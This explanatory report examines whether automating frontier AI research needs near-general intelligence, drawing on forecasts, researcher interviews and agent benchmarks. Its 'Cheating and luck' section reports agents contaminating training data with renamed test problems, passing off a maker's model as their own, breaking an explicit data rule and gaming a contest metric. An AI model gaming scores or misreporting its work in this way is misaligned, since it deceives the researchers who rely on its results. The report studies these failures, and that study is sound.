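# Whether automating AI research requires near-general intelligence

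## The claim that only AI research needs automating, and the objection to it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems. People at a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now do this work with heavy help from their own models. These researchers write training code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Anyone who forecasts when AI will be able to do most paid work (a "timeline") has to judge what would happen if the models took over the rest of the research.

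The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Good's version, the general machine comes first, and designing machines is just one of the things it does well. A common argument that general AI is only a few years away reverses the order. In this argument, AI has to learn only one job, AI research, and the AI that does this job then produces AI that can do the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research."

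Critics reply that AI research is too broad to count as a narrow job, because it requires judgment, communication, open-ended exploration and unwritten know-how. They argue that an AI with all of these abilities would already be close to generally intelligent, so little of the work of reaching general intelligence would be left for it to do.

### The terms

Frontier AI research is the work, including engineering, that leading laboratories do to make more capable AI models. The term excludes making chips and most machine learning work in university departments.

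Full automation means that AI does every task of frontier AI research at least as well as the people who do it now, with no human needed. Well-known forecasts often concern something looser. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a chance of more than 60% that AI research with no human involved will happen by the end of 2028. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes this as an AI that could plausibly build its own successor alone. An AI that did so slowly and wastefully would fit that description but fall short of full automation. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a system much closer to full automation. It is called ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and can stand in for any remote research worker at frontier AI companies.

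Near-general intelligence is the ability to do most of the cognitive work that people do for pay, including work the system wasn't specifically trained to do. In this report, "general AI" means an AI with that ability. The definition includes work outside the system's training because a company could train a model specifically on AI research, and the dispute is over how good that model would be at anything else.

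The critics' view, in short, is that AI research is AI-complete: it requires general intelligence, so automating it is as hard as building general AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Erik Mueller used the term AI-complete in his 1987 doctoral dissertation. Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* applied it to whole areas of the field, including natural language, vision, robotics and learning. His reason for including learning is close to the present dispute, since he took learning to include the design and analysis of experiments and thought that the ultimate learning machine, once built, would acquire general intelligence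 by itself.

The analogy is loose, though. Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into it. Nobody has such a proof for any AI-complete problem, so the label only expresses a belief about difficulty. It is also hard to tell whether these beliefs were right. Translation between languages used to be a standard example, and language models now translate well. This may mean that translation never needed general intelligence. But the models that learned to translate can also write programs and answer questions about law, which seems to better support the view that translation requires a good deal of general intelligence.

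### The argument in premises

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Eth and Davidson number their steps. Written out, the argument for a short timeline needs five:

1. Frontier AI research calls for a narrower set of abilities than human work as a whole, so an AI could have what the research takes and still be unable to do most other work.
2. No task within the research, the hardest ones included, is beyond such an AI.
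3. AI will take over all of the research well before it can do most other work.
4. Once AI does the research, AI progress runs several times faster.
5. The faster progress soon removes whatever still keeps AI from doing other work.

It follows that automating AI research is a shortcut to general AI, which arrives sooner than it would have if people had kept doing the research.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI research is narrow because people do it entirely on computers. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, implements an experiment, interprets the result and starts again, with no need for a robot or wet laboratory. He adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple. One of them, the residual connection, makes a network layer compute f(x) + x instead of f(x).

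However, Aschenbrenner's examples of work that AI can leave for later are mostly physical, such as robotics, biology experiments and haircuts. They show that AI research doesn't require physical work, but not that it needs less judgment than accountancy or law, and he doesn't really claim that it does. He expects the AI that takes over the research to resemble a remote worker as intelligent as the smartest humans, which is close to general AI, at least for work at a screen. He does allow that the first such systems may have limitations in other fields. Still, his chapter doesn't support quoting his line to argue that AI can skip most office work.

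He has a better argument for expecting AI research to be automated early, even if it isn't especially easy to automate. Researchers at AI companies know their own job better than any other, so they will find it natural to train models to do it, and a company that succeeds gains an edge over its competitors.

The premise that progress would speed up has the most detailed support. Eth and Davidson start from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company with enough chips to train a frontier model of early 2025 could probably use them afterwards to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies grows with the training budget because, under the usual rule for matching a model's size to that budget, a hundredfold larger budget goes with a model only ten times larger, and the computing power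 needed to run a copy grows in proportion to the model's size. Within a few years, the chips that trained a model could run many millions of copies of it.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that one copy of an AI may not equal one researcher. The first AI able to do all of the research might have to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to close that gap within months or a few years. They roughly estimate, in what they call speculation, that the efficiency of AI software would then double every month or two instead of about every six months as it does now, a speed-up of three to six times.

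Aschenbrenner's figures are much larger. He assumes tens of millions of graphics processors and estimates from 2024 prices that they could generate about a trillion tokens (word fragments) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the processors could do the thinking of roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if half the processors are reserved for experiments. He expects only a tenfold speed-up in progress, rather than one proportional to the added thinking, because the number of experiments would still depend on the supply of chips.

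Eth and Davidson begin their analysis at the point when AI can do all AI research. Their calculation doesn't depend on whether AI can also do other jobs by then, such as a tax adviser's. Their report therefore supports the claim that progress would then speed up, but not the claim that AI research will be automated before other work. People who argue for short timelines need both claims.

Aschenbrenner argues least for the last premise. He writes that automated research would "quickly solve" the limitations that keep AI from work in other fields. That may be right where the obstacle is a poor algorithm, but better research helps less directly where the obstacle is missing data about how people do a job. He concedes that no data on robot movements compares to the internet's store of text, but expects cleverer training methods to make up for the lack.

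### Three claims inside the objection

The sentence "AI research already requires near-general intelligence" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The objection can mean that research uses the same abilities as most other work, which would make premise 1, that the research is narrow, false. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this way in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), claiming that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. To count against premise 1, the claim has to be about machines, because the abilities a person uses for a task are not always the ones a program needs. Shapiro gives the example of James Slagle's program SAINT, which solved integrals at the level of first-year calculus students. Students who can do this can usually do many other things, but SAINT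 could not, and its more powerful successors are ordinary mathematical software that few people would call intelligent.

The objection can also be a claim about timing, that AI will be able to do AI research at about the same time as most other work. This denies premise 3, which says that research comes well before the rest. The claim would follow if both kinds of work required the same abilities, but it could be true even if the abilities were quite different, because companies train their models for office work and research side by side, and the same growth in computing power improves both. Testing this version requires comparing how fast AI is improving at the two kinds of work, since an analysis of what researchers do won't settle it.

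In the remaining version of the objection, the critic grants that AI may be able to do most of the job, including writing the code, running the experiments and tuning the settings, without being at all general. But a few tasks, such as choosing which problem to spend the next six months on, may require the full range of human ability. The critic therefore denies premise 2, that no task in the research is out of reach for a narrower AI. People who expect automation soon take this version seriously. Clark thinks that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. His response to this doubt is that radical new ideas may be unnecessary, since the field advances mainly by scaling up what works and fixing what breaks. Aschenbrenner expects the last tenth of the job to be unusually hard, and guesses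 that this will delay automation by a couple of years.

### Why the dates decide how much the shortcut is worth

All three versions affect a forecast only through the gap between the date when AI takes over AI research and the date when general AI would have arrived anyway. Some hypothetical dates illustrate how much the forecast depends on this gap.

Suppose that general AI would come in 2037 if people kept doing the research, and that progress runs four times faster once AI does it. If AI takes over in 2029, the remaining eight years of progress take two, and general AI comes in 2031, six years early. If AI takes over in 2036, the one remaining year takes three months, and general AI comes nine months early.

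In general, let G be the year in which general AI would come unaided, R the year in which AI takes over the research, and s the factor by which progress then speeds up. The shortcut is

(G − R) × (1 − 1/s) years.

The second factor is always below 1, however large s becomes, so the shortcut can never be longer than the gap G − R. With G fixed at 2037:

| AI takes over the research in | Progress 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 10 times faster |
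|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4 years saved | 6 years saved | 7.2 years saved |
| 2033 | 2 years saved | 3 years saved | 3.6 years saved |
| 2036 | 6 months saved | 9 months saved | about 11 months saved |

Doubling the speed of AI research in 2029 would bring general AI forward by more than four times as much as a tenfold speed-up in 2036. Much of the literature on automated AI research is about the size of the speed-up, s, and how it depends on the number of copies, the number of chips and how steeply returns diminish. But s has little effect on when general AI arrives unless there is a wide gap between automating AI research and reaching general AI.

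AI will take over AI research gradually, but the formula treats the takeover as a single event. This matters for the objection that only the few hardest tasks need general ability. If the objection is right, full automation can't come before general AI, so it can't make general AI arrive sooner. Partial automation still could. Aschenbrenner guesses that AI doing more than 90% of the work would triple the pace of research. If that began in 2031, general AI would arrive in 2033 instead of 2037, with people still doing the last tenth of the work.

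### What the objection leaves standing

If automating AI research requires near-general intelligence, the two will arrive at about the same time, but that time could still be early. Suppose, using the invented dates again, that there were strong evidence that AI will do every task of frontier AI research by 2029. The shortcut argument would then put general AI in 2031. If the objection is right, the AI that does the research in 2029 is itself close to general, so the date is two years earlier. The objection supports a later date only if the evidence for early automation of the whole job is weak, for instance because it comes mostly from coding tasks and covers little of the rest.

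General AI could also arrive soon without help from automated research. Erdil and Barnett expect growing computing power to widen the range of tasks AI can do until AI has spread through the economy, and they reject the view that it will take over science first. They think this could take several years or even decades. Someone who expects growing computing power to achieve this sooner can accept everything they say about the breadth of research and still expect general AI soon.

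The objection also doesn't affect the step from general AI to AI far beyond human ability, which is the subject of most of Aschenbrenner's chapter. That step doesn't depend on whether the first AI to do research could also have done everything else. If AI took over the research in 2036, general AI would arrive only nine months sooner, but progress would still be running four times faster in 2037.

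## What the work of an AI researcher consists of

Whether frontier AI research is narrow work depends on what researchers do, and nobody has measured this well. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about their work and what AI might take over within five years. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open-source projects. The others specialised in subjects such as model architectures or interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model).

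### The tasks in order

A researcher begins a project by choosing a problem. One of Owen's interviewees described looking for a question that matters and still has room for progress. Another said that a dull topic spoils all the work that follows. The researcher then turns an idea for approaching the problem into a hypothesis precise enough to test, for example that a certain change will improve some measure of the system by a certain amount. Next, the researcher plans an experiment whose result could either support the hypothesis or count against it.

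Researchers then write the code, usually starting with a simple version and adding complexity gradually. Sometimes they also speed up existing code by timing it, changing the slow part and timing it again. They also have to find and fix bugs. When a saved model fails to load properly, one interviewee's method is to run everything on a single machine, compare the result with a known good one, then put the complications back one at a time until something breaks.

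The researcher then runs the experiments, a step that people who work with small models barely mentioned. Interpreting the results takes more thought. If a model gets half the questions in a category wrong, the researcher reads through its answers and may find that one recurring behavior causes most of the errors.

Running large training jobs is a separate kind of work. Someone has to divide the chips among jobs, write the launch scripts, track down network and hardware faults, and watch the logs for signs of trouble. One interviewee kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each would run.

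Researchers coordinate throughout their work. Six of the eight stressed communication, by which they mostly meant informal talk within a project, such as answering a question that is holding up a colleague. Formal writing mattered less to them, and one called writing the paper the easiest part. Researchers also compete for the same chips, so they have to persuade others that their ideas deserve some.

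In practice the tasks overlap. A researcher coding a new architecture may get a strange result, guess its cause and design a small experiment to test the guess before the main experiment has begun. An AI that takes over the coding therefore needs some skill at forming hypotheses and interpreting results, if only on a small scale.

The tasks also differ greatly in how long they take. Six of the eight interviewees called planning and hypotheses extremely important, but their descriptions suggest these take little time. All eight said engineering and debugging take a lot of time.

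### What the eight expected AI to take over

Owen sorted the tasks by how hard they looked to automate:

| Task | Outlook in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research direction | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Planning experiments in detail | Unclear | Interviewees disagreed on how formulaic it is |
| Writing first versions of code | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
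| Making code more efficient | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to verify, and even simple ones save time |
| Interpreting results | Harder | Needs reliable reasoning about new situations |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | Many details are missing from AI's training data |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though mistakes may be costly |

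Everyone expected automation to start with engineering, but they disagreed about how far it would go in five years. Two thought that agents would write and run experiments from a description in plain English, which could cover half their work or more, based on how they said they spend their time. Two others expected little effect on research, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% very optimistic. The other four expected better assistants but few fully automated tasks.

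Some of this disagreement was more about the value of automation than about AI's abilities. Owen asked the interviewees to imagine an agent that could replace a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) with a variant that needs less compute, train the model a little further and report how well it performs. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on such variants, said such an agent would automate 60% of the job. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both could be right about their own work, so a single figure for how much of AI research can be automated would not mean much.

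The second researcher also doubted that coding can be separated from the rest of the work. People who code a new method themselves learn which decisions it involves, and they need that knowledge when the results look wrong. This is a good reason to expect less from AI that does only the coding. It is a weaker reason to doubt full automation, since an AI that both wrote the code and interpreted the results could keep track of those decisions itself.

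When asked what stood in the way of automating AI research, four interviewees named reliability and four named open-ended planning, such as working out how to raise a score from 75% to 80% by any means. Three named making use of long contexts, two named deep reasoning and two named novelty. Some expected big improvements in reliability, planning and long-context use within five years, but nobody predicted this for deep reasoning or novelty. Only two people raised each of these last two obstacles, and they were judging the models of 2024.

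The automation of coding has since advanced quickly. By June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote four-fifths of the company's code and that human review had become the constraint. This is the company's own figure, and it measures only code, not research as a whole. But the interviewees who worried about reliability had predicted the shift to reviewing, since if people must inspect everything an AI produces, the inspection takes up some of the time saved.

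Researchers also disagree about the value of better judgment in choosing experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. One replied that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than all the others, so an AI that could identify them might speed up progress considerably.

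### How broad the required abilities are

Erdil and Barnett, in their Epoch AI essay, argue that research looks like reasoning from the outside but mostly consists of other things. Their main example is the medical scientist. They took the 14 tasks listed for that job in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and judged whether someone could do each with language, logic and mathematics alone. The database scores each task for its importance to the job:

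| Importance | Task of a medical scientist (shortened) | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop methods and instruments for medical use | No |
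| 78 | Teach medical and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study human and animal physiology | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate causes and spread of disease | No |
| 70 | Use microscopes, spectrometers and similar equipment | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry | Yes |
| 60 | Advise physicians and other researchers | Yes |

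Only six tasks pass, and only one of them is among the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, label the tasks of 12 common research occupations as needing reasoning alone, complex computer use, or physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things and "advanced agency", the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. They therefore claim that an AI able to do all of this work could do most other jobs.

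Much of this doesn't apply to AI research, which has no wet laboratory. Four of the eight tasks marked "no" are plainly bench work: handling toxic materials, evaluating drugs and microorganisms, preparing samples and using equipment. If those four are excluded, reasoning is enough for six of the remaining ten tasks. The other four "no" tasks are harder to dismiss because they combine bench work with investigation, and AI researchers also plan studies, develop methods and look for the causes of what they observe.

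The labels are also rough, and Erdil and Barnett call them guesses. They fit poorly with the essay's conclusion. The essay lists coordination with other people among the abilities that make research hard to automate, but the table classifies teaching, advising and conferring with health departments as reasoning alone.

Apart from physical work, Erdil and Barnett list three demands: operating software through its graphical interface, managing complex projects over a long time, and coordinating with human teams. (They argue separately that extra thinking is a poor substitute for the computing power that experiments need.) Operating graphical software matters less in AI research than in most office jobs, because researchers do much of their work as text in a code editor or terminal. Managing long projects matters just as much as in those jobs. Coordinating with people matters for as long as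 they remain in the laboratory, though AI workers would mostly have to coordinate with each other. One of Forethought's interviewees thought this could bring large gains, partly because many AI workers could be copies of the same model.

The remaining part of the breadth argument is therefore the claim that AI research requires agency, long projects and coordination. This list is shorter than the one for medical science, but lawyers, accountants and managers need the same three things. If AI research does require them, the premise that it needs a narrower set of abilities than other work is doubtful.

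### What researchers believed in 2025

Researchers still divide the work much as they did in 2024. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies. Seventeen described a similar route to automated research, in which AI first gets very good at coding, then needs less and less supervision, and finally makes discoveries itself. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

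Two of the 25 thought that the difficulty lies in judging ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of them. A doctoral student said judging may be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

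The interviewees disagreed about whether current trends will continue until AI can match the labour of human AI researchers. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed the question as expecting this. Most of those at frontier companies thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected that it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Sceptics said that AI still lacked memory, creativity or taste, or couldn't tell true hypotheses from false ones.

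The figure of 12 out of 21 is not a reliable measure of opinion in the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on related subjects, and recruited ten through contacts and recommendations. Company researchers see more of the newest models, but they also chose to work there, and their employers profit from optimism. The agreement about which tasks are hard is better evidence, because it holds among people who disagree about almost everything else. Owen adds that AI researchers in earlier surveys tended to put their own occupation among the harder ones to automate fully. Most people probably overrate the difficulty of their own job, but the surveys don't support the idea that research will be automated first.

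Experts who met to discuss the question didn't settle it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 for company researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, trace the split to different pictures of how automation proceeds:

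- AI takes over more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but the improvements get too small to sustain the acceleration.
- Some tasks stay with people and hold back everything else. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time.
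- Research keeps producing new kinds of work that only people can do.

The last picture poses a problem for judging automation by a fixed list of tasks, because an AI could do everything on Owen's 2024 list and still leave people with work that nobody was doing in 2024.

New data may not bring the two groups together either. If AI handles a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress will extend the trend, while people who expect slow progress will answer that those tasks were easy to describe and score, and that the next ones are different. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI advances from engineering to conducting experiments, then to coming up with ideas, and finally to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warn that evidence of progress on them may appear only shortly before full automation.

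### Three questions to ask of each task

A total for the whole job would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to ask the same three questions about each task separately.

The objection holds only if AI research uses many abilities that most other work also needs, and if an AI has no easier way to get the same result.

**Is success easy to check?** Field expects AI to improve faster at AI research than at most other things, partly because a program can test whether code works. When success is easy to test, a company can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the good ones. Even an unreliable model becomes useful, since the test catches its mistakes. But an easy test can mislead. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works on large models such as GPT-3 but may do nothing for the smaller GPT-2,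 so a researcher who tried it only on GPT-2 could reject a good method.

**Can an AI learn the task from laboratories' records?** Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies can collect data on their own research far more easily than on other industries. These companies might therefore automate AI research while still lacking the data to automate other industries. The shortcut argument depends on this possibility. But one of Owen's interviewees spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters that a typical research paper would never mention. A company may have logs of such a problem but no record of how the engineer diagnosed it.

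The answers to the last two questions affect how much we can conclude from the first. If success is easy to check and the records are good, a company can train a model on the task directly, and the model may do it well without the general ability a person would use. If there is neither an easy test nor a useful record, the model has to rely on what it learned from other work, and the case that the task needs near-general intelligence is much stronger. Fixing a bug that produces a clear error message is close to the first case. Choosing a research problem looks closer to the second, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and the records contain little about the problems nobody chose. Large training runs are in between. They produce plenty of logs, but repeating one to see whether a different decision would have been better can be extremely expensive.

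## Writing code and improving a measured score

AI has advanced furthest on research tasks whose results a program can score quickly and reliably. Researchers call these tasks verifiable. For example, making a training script run faster is verifiable because a program can time the new version to check whether it is faster.

An agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. On a verifiable task, it repeatedly changes the code, runs it, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had agents do this with the training code of a small language model, and they ran 700 experiments in two days, as Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026).

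*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as hill climbing. Nobody can calculate in advance which change to a training recipe will help, so the agent must try one and see whether a noisy score goes up. It does better than blind trial and error because it has learned from published work what usually helps and can reason about why a change worked.

When each attempt takes little time and compute, agents can search by brute force. In *AutoScientists* (2026), each attempt was a five-minute training run on one chip. A single agent took 65 attempts to reach a score that three teams of agents reached in 34.

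The same score can serve as a reward in training. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) proposed rewarding a model whenever it beats the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes this kind of training, with one model proposing changes to the speedrun code and another writing them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to generate research tasks in bulk and train a model on agents' attempts at them.

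### Agents and experts on the same budget

RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of agents with experts on seven problems in machine learning engineering. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a program scores the solutions, so agents and experts can attempt the same problem under the same time limits. Agents did better than experts under short time limits and worse under long ones.

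This result is a little puzzling, because if an agent beats an expert on a budget of $1,000, a company could presumably run it twice and get twice the gain. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, explains the result with a model of apple picking. An agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those cheaply, more spending adds little, while people go on finding other kinds. METR adds that if agents stopped falling behind at large budgets across all of frontier AI research, that would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

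The NanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison on code that people have already worked hard to improve. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model, as quickly as possible, until its error on unseen text falls to a fixed level. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the record time dropped from 45 minutes to under two. The contest is tiny by frontier standards, but at least one of its inventions, a method called Muon for updating a model's weights, has been used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

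In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce known records, starting from the previous record's code. Even with hints, the best agent recovered only 46% of the human speed-up. Within a year, agents were helping to set records. A review by METR (April 2026) found that four of the first 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person. Three of them cut the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%, according to *Aster* (2026). For the fourth, the AI system found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate, but thought recent human records looked much the same.

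METR then compared what such gains cost with AI agents and with human contestants. It started six models from a record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two prolific contestants and a language model's estimates of the hours behind each record. METR re-ran the agents' solutions many times and measured gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5.

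METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same gain the "expenditure horizon". Below it, the agent is the cheaper choice. The horizon depends heavily on the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

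On the middle assumption, these agents are worth a few thousand dollars of human effort, in a contest where people have put in about $250,000 worth. Most of the agents' spending went on experiments. METR attributes some of that to its own wasteful set-up, but doubts that a cheaper one would have led to much larger gains.

Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Plushcap's summary, which has the same title, gives a starting point of 3,290 steps and a best human claim of 2,600. Prime Intellect's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows that Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. According to Plushcap's summary, the leading models mostly found known techniques.

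People also kept improving. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had reached 2,930 steps after about 10,000 runs, ahead of a human best of 2,990. The later human claim of 2,600 steps is well ahead of both.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's best-known result of this kind looks far more impressive. The company gives each new model the code for training a small language model on ordinary processors and measures how much faster the model can make it run. Clark lists the average speed-ups that Anthropic has reported:

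| Model | Date | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, which implies that nobody had optimised it much beforehand. The speedrun code had already been through 77 rounds of improvement when METR's agents received it, and their best gain was 1.5%. A frontier laboratory has both kinds of code, and the 52-fold figure is a poor guide to how much an agent can improve code that the laboratory's engineers have already tuned.

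Companies also self-report the share of their code written by AI. Besides Anthropic's figure of four-fifths, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but much less than eightfold, because code is only one input to research and people write more of it when it takes less effort.

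### Training a model for a test

Post-training turns a "base" model, which only continues text, into a usable assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one chip to post-train a small base model for a particular test, such as one on competition mathematics or medical advice. The agents had to find their own data and choose their own methods. The study covered four base models and seven tests, and compared the agents' models with the versions that the base models' makers had post-trained.

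The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions and 7.5% for the untrained models. Some of this gain came from formatting, because the untrained models often failed to put correct answers in the required form. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples, they scored 18.1% without any training.

Agents did beat the model makers on narrow targets. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of issuing correct commands to other software, where Google's own version scores 67%. But the agent had to improve only that score, while Google had to build a model that was good at many things. Later results in *TrainExplorer* (2026) are also uneven. On one of the four base models, GPT-5.6 Sol's version averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. It was ahead on software commands (93.5% to 84%) and far behind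 on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%).

Zhou and colleagues removed this advantage by requiring a single model to be good at six kinds of task. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, worked for 104 hours and cost about $12,000 in total. The agents' model averaged 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the maker's standard assistant. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the assistant scored 47.9.

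This is the strongest result so far for agents on a task of this kind, though it somewhat overstates their ability. Their model was well behind in logic and mathematics but made up for it with a high score on multi-step actions in a simulated household. The maker's separate reasoning model scored 80.5 and 63.0. The agents also had a lot of help from software that Zhou and colleagues had built to run the jobs, recover from crashes and keep test questions out of the training data.

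### Cheating and luck

An agent that can raise a score honestly can often raise it dishonestly too, and the score alone does not reveal which it did. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the agents' code, and it flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, for training on test material in 12 of 84 runs. In one case the agent had copied test problems into its training data and changed the names of the functions. Another agent, whose own training attempts had failed, submitted the maker's finished model as its own work. A third noted early on that the rules forbade generating data with OpenAI's models but did so hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

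METR's agents found subtler tricks. One agent froze part of the model it was training once the model's error came within 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest but is useless for training anything else. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were worth adopting, but called most of them "fiddling with knobs".

Luck can look like progress even when an agent follows every rule. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing and scores each of them once. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original code, and this apparent gain grows as the agent tries more changes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress on the speedrun, but METR found no gain when it re-ran their final code.

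The solution is to repeat the measurement, since averaging eight runs cuts the scatter almost threefold. Zhou and colleagues' agents noticed the problem in their own records and re-tested 23 of their best models. Of these, 19 had scored higher the first time than their average on the re-tests. The average correction was only 0.4 points, so luck doesn't explain that result.

### Gains that disappear in larger models

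Two projects at Anthropic applied the loop to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model plays the part of people who must one day supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

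(trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model at full ability − weak model)

Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five more days. The Decoder reports that the copies started from deliberately vague directions and shared a forum. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they had 112 hours between them, so the agents had about seven times as long. A company may not care about the extra hours at $22 each, but some of the agents' lead probably came from making more attempts.

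Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. But both models in the experiment were small, and the gains vanished when Anthropic tried to carry them over to a production model.

A second project, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, did better on this point. Its agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. According to the account Anthropic published in August 2026, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, held up in an audit of longer conversations, and beat ideas from experienced researchers. That last comparison is easier to win than one against researchers who have had the same time to test and revise their ideas. The 4.5-fold increase in size is also modest compared with the gap between the speedrun's model, which has 124 million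 parameters, and frontier models, which METR puts above 100 billion, some 800 times more.

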